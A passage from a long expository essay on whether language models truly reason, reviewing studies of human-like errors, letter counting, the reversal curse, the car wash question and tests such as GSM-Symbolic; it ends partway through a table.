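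The human ceiling therefore does not hold in mathematics, at least for systems that combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and search. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge had a part in it. The objection is stronger in subjects such as history or political strategy, where no program can check an answer and human raters often provide the score. People can often recognise better work than they could produce, so training on their ratings may still take a model past them. But this training cannot reliably reward an insight that the raters mistake for an error.

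## Errors that resemble human errors

Language models have proved theorems that no person had proved, but many of them also make mistakes that psychologists have observed in people for decades. Some critics take these mistakes as evidence of imitation. Their argument goes like this:

1. Language models make many of the mistakes that people make.
2. The best explanation is that they copied the mistakes from text that people wrote.
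3. So the models mimic flawed human performance and do not reason.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. People also pick up mistakes from one another, and someone who repeats that lightning never strikes the same place twice can still work out which of two trains will arrive first. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models*, much as Scott Alexander does, that a simple training objective does not show that a model only memorises patterns.

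The second premise is more interesting because experiments can test it. Copying is only one of several reasons people and models might make the same mistake.

### Three explanations for a shared mistake

If thousands of web pages repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts text well will learn to finish the sentence the same way, simply copying what people wrote.

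People and models might instead reach answers in a similar way, by relating a problem to familiar patterns rather than working from its abstract structure. They would then struggle with the same problems even if the model's training text contained no wrong answers.

People and language models might also have adapted sensibly to the same world. Suppose that 90% of arguments with believable conclusions are good, that 80% of those with unbelievable conclusions are bad, and that both kinds are equally common. Someone who judges arguments only by whether the conclusion is believable will then be right 85% of the time with very little effort. In a psychology experiment where half the arguments of each kind are valid, the same habit gives a score of 50%.

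| Explanation | Where shared errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Where people often write the wrong answer | Different text, or training that rewards correct answers |
| Shared reliance on patterns | On the same new problems, with irrelevant details making a difference | Making the system rely more on a problem's structure |
| Adaptation to the same world | Where a rule of thumb that usually works happens to fail | Experience of situations where the rule is unreliable |

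More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, if familiar patterns are usually a good guide, adaptation would explain why both people and models came to rely on them.

### Content effects

People reason more accurately about familiar situations, and when the logically correct answer is also believable. Psychologists call this a content effect. Consider this argument:

- No mammals live in the sea.
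- All whales live in the sea.
- Therefore, no whales are mammals.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The first premise is that no mammal lives in the sea, and the second is that all whales do, so it follows that no whale is a mammal. People are tempted to call the argument invalid because the first premise and the conclusion are false.

The opposite mistake, accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, is more common. For example, all doctors went to university, and some people who went to university are rich, but it doesn't follow that some doctors are rich, because the rich graduates could all be lawyers. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

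The Wason card task shows a similar effect. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They then see that they need to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

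In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022, later updated with newer models), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of both kinds and gave them to people and five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the syllogisms (arguments like the one about whales), people and all five models were more accurate when the content supported the logic. On the card task, people and three of the models clearly did better with realistic rules, but the evidence for the other two models was weaker. Individual syllogisms that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models.

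Because the problems were new, the models could not have copied the answers, although they could have learned a general habit from human writing. The resemblance was also imperfect. On the card task, the models were right more often than people and chose the D and the 3 less often, but they were more likely to choose a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. This is evidence against the copying explanation, which predicts that the models' most common mistake would be the same as people's. The evidence is weak, because the models' errors looked more human under a different scoring method.

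Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether models copied these habits from human errors in their training text or acquired them because most of that text is believable. They suggest testing this by changing the training text or objective. If a model trained on text without human reasoning errors still showed content effects, copying could not be the whole explanation.

### Errors that later models avoided

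In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested more directly whether language models copy human errors. Their test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them probable. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. A model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one from the same family with 125 million.

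Lin and her colleagues had dropped some questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so its low score partly reflects how they chose the questions. The effect of model size is more informative than the score. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. We would expect this if the models were copying human text, because a larger model learns both facts and popular falsehoods more thoroughly.

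OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5's, but that training on human feedback improved it a lot. The falsehoods were still in the text GPT-4 had learned from, but the later training did not reward the model for repeating them.

Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar change in 2023, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. As OpenAI's early models grew, they gave the intuitive wrong answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even on new versions of the questions and when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning.

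The argument from shared errors therefore fits early models better than later ones. It also has to explain why models that learned from similar text stopped making the errors. Copying can explain this, but only if one accepts that later training changes how a model answers.

### Everyday reasoning in people and models

The best recent evidence for a shared way of reasoning comes from Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday events and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one question, some soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Another asks where a painting is after Ali, who is south of it, turns around. (It is still to the north.)

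People answered only 71% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy depended on details that should not matter. On the question about turning around, accuracy was 64% when the object to the north was a distant city and 58% when it was something nearby, like a painting. The largest effect came from a follow-up experiment, where 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same when the coffee was replaced with stew.

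Many models had trouble with the same questions as people. The closest match was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that got 61% right. Its results across the 22 groups of questions had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The frequency of word sequences did not account for the resemblance, so the models were probably not just repeating common phrases. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they were asked a question again, and they wrote justifications for their wrong answers, so people's errors were not just lapses of attention either.

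Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to structure, such as whether it was north or south of Ali. Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

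They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. This is a strong reply to critics who treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that models do not reason, because the same argument would show that people do not reason either.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. People's accuracy varied with content, so disabling the parts of a model that respond to content was bound to remove some of the resemblance. Disabling them also made the models less accurate, which by itself would make them resemble people less. Nobody did a corresponding experiment on the people. The difference between stew and coffee also fits the adaptation explanation well, because people usually heat stew on a stove and make coffee in other ways.

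The strongest models in the comparison resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, and both avoided many common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that better training after pretraining taught these models to match more suitable patterns. The researchers could not examine either model's internal workings, so they could not rule out that the models had switched to more abstract reasoning.

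### When models are too literal

Some of the human "errors" in the stew question may be good guesses about what the speaker means. Someone who mentions a stew and then says that Ali turned on the stove probably means that Ali is going to heat the stew. "Colder" is right only if the reader doesn't assume this. Linguists call this pragmatic inference, and people who didn't do it in ordinary conversation would seem obtuse.

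Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) treated such inferences as the correct answers in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, using two kinds of "if" sentence. In one, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he hasn't. Over 88% of people's answers to such questions followed the usual reading, that he gets the money only if he mows, though logically he might still get it for some other reason.

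The other kind is a biscuit conditional, named after an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John isn't hungry. John's hunger doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven, so the expected answer is that there is. People gave that answer 57% of the time.

The models mostly applied one rule to both kinds. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept close to formal logic, in which nothing follows when the "if" part is false. Eight others read every "if" as "only if", which works for the lawn but makes the pizza disappear. Each model faced 36 test questions of each kind across the four languages:

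| | Expected answers about cases like the lawn | Expected answers about cases like the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 36 | 1 of 36 |

Reasoning models did no better on average than other models. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models are good at the literal meaning of sentences and poor at using context.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are. A model lost a point for not inferring that Paul went unpaid, although that conclusion does not follow logically. By the same standard, 43% of people's answers about cases like the pizza were wrong. The questions also began with "Based on what Mary says", which could encourage a strict reading. The models' inflexibility is still notable, since people on the whole distinguished the two kinds of sentence and most of the models did not.

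This result is hard to explain by copying. The web is full of offers and promises that people interpret in the usual way, so a model that simply reproduced human habits should interpret them that way too. A model that takes every sentence literally would do well on the stew question and badly on the lawn question, so some of the strong models' advantage over people in everyday reasoning could come from literalness rather than better reasoning. No one has tested this by giving the same models both sets of questions. Morosi and colleagues tested models in October and November 2025, so their results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

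### Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model intended to make the same choices as people, good or bad, whereas most developers want models to make fewer human mistakes. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as text and calculated the training loss only on the participants' choices. The number of parameters they added was 0.15% of the number in Llama.

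Centaur's average loss on the choices of the 10% of participants held back for testing was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It also predicted choices better than Llama in some experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new cover story and a set of logical reasoning problems.

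Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Their critics doubt that it works the way people do, and some doubt that it could contribute to such a theory even if it predicted behaviour perfectly.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it is given. On four tasks that Centaur had predicted especially well, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". On all four, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still did better than those models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

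The test with misleading instructions is less damaging to Centaur than the test without instructions. Centaur had to predict what a participant would do next, and the record showed participants pressing other keys despite the order to answer "J", so a good predictor should ignore the order. The results without instructions are more troubling because they show how much Centaur can predict without being given the task instructions. Still, it predicted significantly better with the full text, so it used some of that information. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme.

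Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur make a series of choices by itself, which is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time. Suppose someone chooses the left of two slot machines 50 times and then the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch machines.

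Centaur had a similar weakness. In one task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swapped halfway through. In some runs Centaur never adapted to the change. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices in this task but adapted more like a human, though the comparison was with a simulated learner rather than real participants. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people.

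Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a task of choosing between exploring and sticking with a known option, and found that it earned about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that, in the same task, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. A model can thus match people's average score without showing the behaviour the task was designed to measure.

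### Whether predicting behaviour explains it

Even a model that passed all these tests might not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. But if an experiment produced such data, researchers could train a model like Centaur to fit it. Centaur's success with real data therefore reveals little about why people behave as they do.

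Binz and colleagues found that Centaur was much worse at predicting an artificial agent than at predicting people (35% accuracy compared with 64%). This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but it does not address Orr and colleagues' objection that the same method could have tuned it to almost anything.

The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the basic limits of the human mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy on one task when given information about it but no special training. They call the comparison descriptive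 because they had to estimate the models' probabilities from repeated answers. All these critics agree that producing the same output as a person does not show that a system produced it in the same way. This also applies to Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison, so they needed evidence from inside the models.

A model that explains nothing may still help researchers find explanations. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, test them on choices simulated by Centaur, and revise the weaker theory each time. Jagadish had helped build Centaur, and Strittmatter was one of the critics who found that it behaved unlike people.

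After 25 rounds, the better of the two final theories was that people check the most reliable feature first and stop if the difference is large enough. Otherwise they weigh up all the features. The researchers then compared its predictions with real people's choices in ten experiments that had played no part in the search:

| Theory | Typical error in the predicted share of choices |
|---|---|
| Best theory found with Centaur | 14 percentage points |
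| Best theories found with real people | 13 percentage points |
| Decide by the most reliable feature that differs | 33 percentage points |
| Count which product wins on more features | 40 percentage points |

The theories from real people had an advantage, because the agents had developed them using the same ten experiments. The result is good evidence that Centaur captured something real about human choices. The theory is also simple enough to state and test, unlike Centaur. But the researchers tried only one kind of task, which was close to Centaur's training data. Participants received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so the task did not include the conditions in which Namazova and colleagues found Centaur least like people.

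## Failures on tasks that people find easy

For much of 2024, leading language models insisted that "strawberry" contains two Rs. Critics take mistakes like this as evidence that the models do not reason even when they solve hard problems. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who can reason about hard problems can also solve easy problems of the same kind.
2. Language models get easy problems wrong.
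3. So when they solve hard problems, they are not reasoning.

The first premise fits people fairly well because they mostly learn easy things first. Someone who can do calculus learned to compare decimals years earlier. Language models do not learn in that order, so a task easy for a person may be hard for a model. The premise has exceptions even among people. Most mathematicians cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, which a calculator does instantly, but they are still reasoning when they prove a theorem.

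The argument is stronger when the easy task is part of the hard one. Most proofs don't involve counting letters, so a model that counts them badly may still prove things well. But planning requires checking that the plan achieves its purpose. If a model skips that check in a simple case, we have reason to doubt its complicated plans too.

The argument from failures on easy tasks depends on models making mistakes where people don't. This is in tension with the claim that models copy human errors, though one model could do both on different tasks. A critic could say mimicry works where there is plenty of human text to copy and fails in strange ways elsewhere. If so, strange errors should be most common on subjects people rarely write about. Letter counting fits this prediction, since hardly anyone writes down how many Rs a word has.

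### Four kinds of cause

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed hundreds of studies. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal or about the physical world) and by how far the failure reaches. They call a failure fundamental if it comes from the way language models are built and affects many tasks. Others are limited to one field, and some appear only when researchers reword a problem or change its details. The causes they report fall into four groups:

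| Cause | How it can produce errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | The model does not receive the units that the question is about | Counting letters |
| Training data | The text favours a wrong answer, or gives a fact in only one direction | Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 |
| Architecture and training method | The network cannot combine the information it has, or does not learn to | Multiplying long numbers |
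| Lack of contact with the world | Writers leave out what everybody can see | Physical common sense |

Most real failures have more than one of these causes. Calling several of them "fundamental" is too strong, because researchers have removed them by changing how they train models.

### Counting letters

GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and "STRAWBERRY" as four different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of the word with different capitals, spaces and punctuation that together use 22 distinct tokens. A model has to learn how each token is spelled from indirect evidence, such as passages where someone spells a word out.

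Tokenisation makes counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of Rs in a word is the sum of the numbers of Rs in its tokens. A model that had memorised that "str" contains one R, "aw" none and "berry" two could add these to get three for "strawberry" without receiving the individual letters.

Tokens may not be the main obstacle to counting letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, none of them reasoning models, on words of 4 to 10 letters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. They did worse on longer words and when the letter occurred more often, but the number of tokens in a word made hardly any difference. Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position in the word. Accuracy averaged only 44% for the letter's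 first occurrence and 32% for its last, and it was lower when the letter was inside a long token.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports another obstacle to counting letters, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to give the count immediately, without spelling the word first, and they did little better than guessing between one, two and three. A simple classifier could recover information about the correct count from the models' early and middle layers, but some components near the end then lowered the probability of the right answer. Because the researchers had trained the classifier to count, its success shows that the information was there, but not that the models had done the counting themselves.

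The easiest remedy for miscounting letters is to have the model write the word out letter by letter or run a short program. Rabe and colleagues instead added spelling information to the list of numbers that represents each token. In a model with about 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 13% to 27%. The model never wrote a word backwards correctly, with or without the change. Rabe and colleagues also report that many newer models correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry" but get small variants of the question wrong. Some of those models may have learned the answer to a famous question without learning to count letters.

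### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Many models in 2024 also ranked 9.11 above 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to tokenization too. The first number is often split into the tokens "9", "." and "11" and the second into "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers will choose 9.11.

*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reprints the reasoning of a small Qwen model that compared 9.11 with 9.8. The model correctly wrote that the whole-number parts are equal, but then wrote that .11 must be greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. In numbered chapters and software versions, 9.11 does come after 9.9, so the training text contains many cases where this rule works. Children who are learning decimals make the same mistake, although they see every digit, so this failure is a poor example for critics who say that models go wrong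 where people don't.

Writing out the steps did not help the Qwen model, because the mistake was in one of the steps. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* addresses this by training the model to run a program when it needs one. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested whether the error in a Llama model depends on the prompt's format by comparing the bare question with the same question after "Q:". Both models date from 2024 and have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their errors are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

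### Multiplying long numbers

To multiply two four-digit numbers, you need 16 products of single digits. The digits of the answer depend on them to different degrees:

| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products added at that position | Products that can affect it, including by carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 |
| 3rd | 3 | 6 |
| 4th | 4 | 10 |
| 5th | 3 | 13 |
| 6th | 2 | 15 |
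| 7th | 1 | 16 |
| 8th | 0 | 16 |

The 8th digit can depend on every digit of the two numbers, but their leading digits are usually enough to guess it. The middle digits can't be guessed this way.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer on multiplication problems, and it got fewer than 1% of them right. It soon learned to produce the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. A larger network also failed to learn those four digits.

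Another network of the original size reached 100% when its training examples at first included the written steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time until only the answer was left. The network learned to compute products of digits in its first layer and collect the relevant ones in its second. Rewarding a network for keeping track of the running sum also solved the problem. The architecture could therefore do the multiplication, but ordinary training had led the network to learn shortcuts instead.

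Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found an odder pattern in larger models, which were good at the first digit of a product and bad at the last. A person would find the last digit easier because it takes only one multiplication. For example, a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8 always ends in 6, because 7 times 8 is 56. One remedy is to write numbers backwards, so that the model produces the units digit first and can carry as it goes. Bai and colleagues also used this order.

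Newer models have largely overcome the problem, at least on one test. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the answers right on a multiplication task without writing any steps, and all of them right when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer as filler. The filler contains nothing about the multiplication, but it gives the network more computation before it has to answer. These figures may be somewhat off because the researchers could not start the answer for GPT-5.5 through its interface, which could have affected which responses they could use.

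### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models that had learned "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". In the best-known example, described in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), a model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The shorthand is slightly misleading, since "Fido is a dog" does not imply that any dog is Fido. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "son of". A model has the curse if it learns a fact in one direction but cannot supply the name that came first when given the name that came second.

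The usual explanation is that these models predict text from left to right. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but does not train the model to do the reverse. Song and colleagues note that BERT, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, does not have this problem. Training on more ordinary text may not fix it, because most facts appear rarely and perhaps in only one order.

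This is a failure of recall more than of logic, because Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt. People also recall some things more easily in one order than in the other. Most people can say at once which letter follows R but need a moment to say which comes before it, even though they understand the word "before". They can find the letter by reciting the alphabet from a little earlier, but a model given only the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may have no similar starting point.

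Researchers have tried adding reversed sentences to the training text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a different way and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. This is evidence against the common view that the reversal curse is an unavoidable limit of models that predict the next token, although the model still failed on half the reversals.

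### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a social media user who wanted a clean car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of the software company Opper asked each model the car wash question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which is close to the human rate. But the two results may not be alike, because GPT-5 changed its answer when asked again, while the people who answered correctly might do so every time.

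A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving in a first trial, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model might simply be biased toward driving. One test is to change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car. A model that understands the problem should then switch from driving to walking.

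They first examined seven models whose probabilities they could read, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Let *s*(*d*) be the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive" at distance *d*. If a model understood that the car has to be there, *s* would be negative at every distance. Instead, the results roughly followed

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, *d*) − *c*

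where *c* is about the same at all distances. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the short walk. Six of them switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving even at short distances, but mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place. At 10 metres from a coffee shop, it gave walking a probability of only about 71%.

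Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the best choice, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They tested July 2026 versions of ten models. The table gives the share of answers in which some of the models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the more demanding option:

| | When it was necessary | When it was not |
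|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, although the human scores are slightly inflated because the same people's answers were used to choose which questions to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often acted on one that no longer applied. Questions like the original remained the hardest. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

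Lack of contact with the world seems a natural explanation, and it fits some failures. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman told GPT-3.5 about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate, but often predicted the same when the bag was transparent. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which many such errors disappeared once the prompt spelled out what people can see through a transparent bag.

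The car wash question is different, because models know that washing a car requires the car. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests based on plans that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that made each request look like a calculation problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 55% of the time. When the researchers removed the distracting request, models that had failed could often supply the relevant fact. The benchmark includes only questions that a strong model had got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

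Results for newer models are mixed. In a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking. Opper also asked Claude Opus 4.8, which correctly chose driving. This was only one answer, and the question had been famous for months, so it could have been in the model's training data.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, from her performance, which is what she actually says, including slips and unfinished sentences. The same distinction applies to other abilities. Someone who multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly on paper but makes a mistake in her head because she loses track of the digits still knows how to multiply.

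Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, even though those instructions do not mention where the car has to be. Details about the user's car and where it was parked, without those instructions, raised accuracy only to 30%. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the instructions worked 100 times out of 100 by themselves on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 30% of the time inside a long prompt of the kind that companies use in their products.

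This distinction can excuse any failure, because a defender can always say that the model had the competence and something got in the way. The claim is worth making only if it could be shown to be wrong. The defender should be able to name a change that lets the model show the ability without giving away the answer, and the improvement should carry over to cases where the opposite answer is correct.

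Jo's instructions pass the first part of this test, but the experiment used only the original question, so the instructions may have pushed the model towards driving. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, using their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling the two cases apart, by four percentage points. So there is good evidence that the models have the relevant facts, but weaker evidence that they have a hidden ability to notice when those facts matter, which is a large part of common sense. Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 recognised the flaw in 44% of the requests but still carried on with the task.

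Evidence from inside a model can also suggest that it lacks an ability rather than merely failing to show it. Bai and colleagues looked for the running sums that multiplication requires, and found them much harder to recover from the network that failed than from the one that succeeded. The failing network seems to have lacked the method, so better wording would not have helped.

### Abilities that come in degrees

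People who argue from failure treat an ability as something a system either has or lacks. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) shows that this fits counting poorly. In its test, models count the dots in a picture, and a model's limit is the largest number it still gets exactly right about 80% of the time. In October 2026, the limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 20 dots, only Gemini would usually succeed, and with 300, all three would probably fail. Turning off GPT-5 mini's hidden reasoning reduced its limit from 7 to 2. Most adults can recognise about four objects at a glance, but they have to count larger numbers and eventually lose track too.

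A single right or wrong answer therefore does not prove whether a model has an ability, so a defender of the models cannot accept impressive examples and dismiss embarrassing ones. The pattern of errors is more informative. Someone who has mastered long multiplication will make an occasional mistake on any digit, whereas Bai's network got some digits right and never learned others, which is good evidence that it was not using the full method.

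### Jagged ability and misleading averages

Researchers call a system's ability jagged when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. People are uneven too, but someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others, so a few results indicate a good deal about a person's other abilities. The same inference is much riskier for models.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine puzzles, or 11%, and could solve two without receiving the picture. Claude Fable 5, which excels at reasoning and programming, solved three. The test dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

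Some of these gaps close quickly and unevenly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let models steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones that September, with a person ready to brake. Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished the course on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 never got past 45% in three attempts.

Because language models' abilities are jagged, a model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one. This undermines the first premise of the argument from failure. It also means that winning mathematics medals does not show that a model can be trusted with everyday tasks.

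An average score can hide these failures. Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 84% on a broader set of questions with hidden requirements. But the models averaged only 62% when some object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds of question.

An average score can rise while the ability it is supposed to measure gets worse. When Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering, the share of questions it got right in all ten tries rose from 51% to 58%. But the share fell from 67% to 57% on questions where the hidden requirement applied, so the whole improvement came from questions where it did not.

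## Tests that try to separate reasoning from pattern matching

A single wrong answer is little evidence of how a model reaches its right ones. Researchers have therefore designed tests on which a system that reasons should behave differently from one that matches patterns, answering each problem based on its resemblance to training examples.

The studies use "reasoning" in different senses. Quanta Magazine describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, told the magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, because a system that has seen a problem before could repeat the solution.

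A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A pocket calculator applies its procedure reliably but doesn't write down any steps. A student who copies a proof from a textbook writes valid steps but solves nothing new. People also rely heavily on patterns in everyday reasoning, so a model that uses them may still be reasoning. A more informative test is whether the model's accuracy depends on factors that don't affect the logic, such as the names in a problem or how often similar problems appear on the web.

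### Changing the details of a school problem

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The questions are public, so models may have met them in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of their 25 models:

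| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
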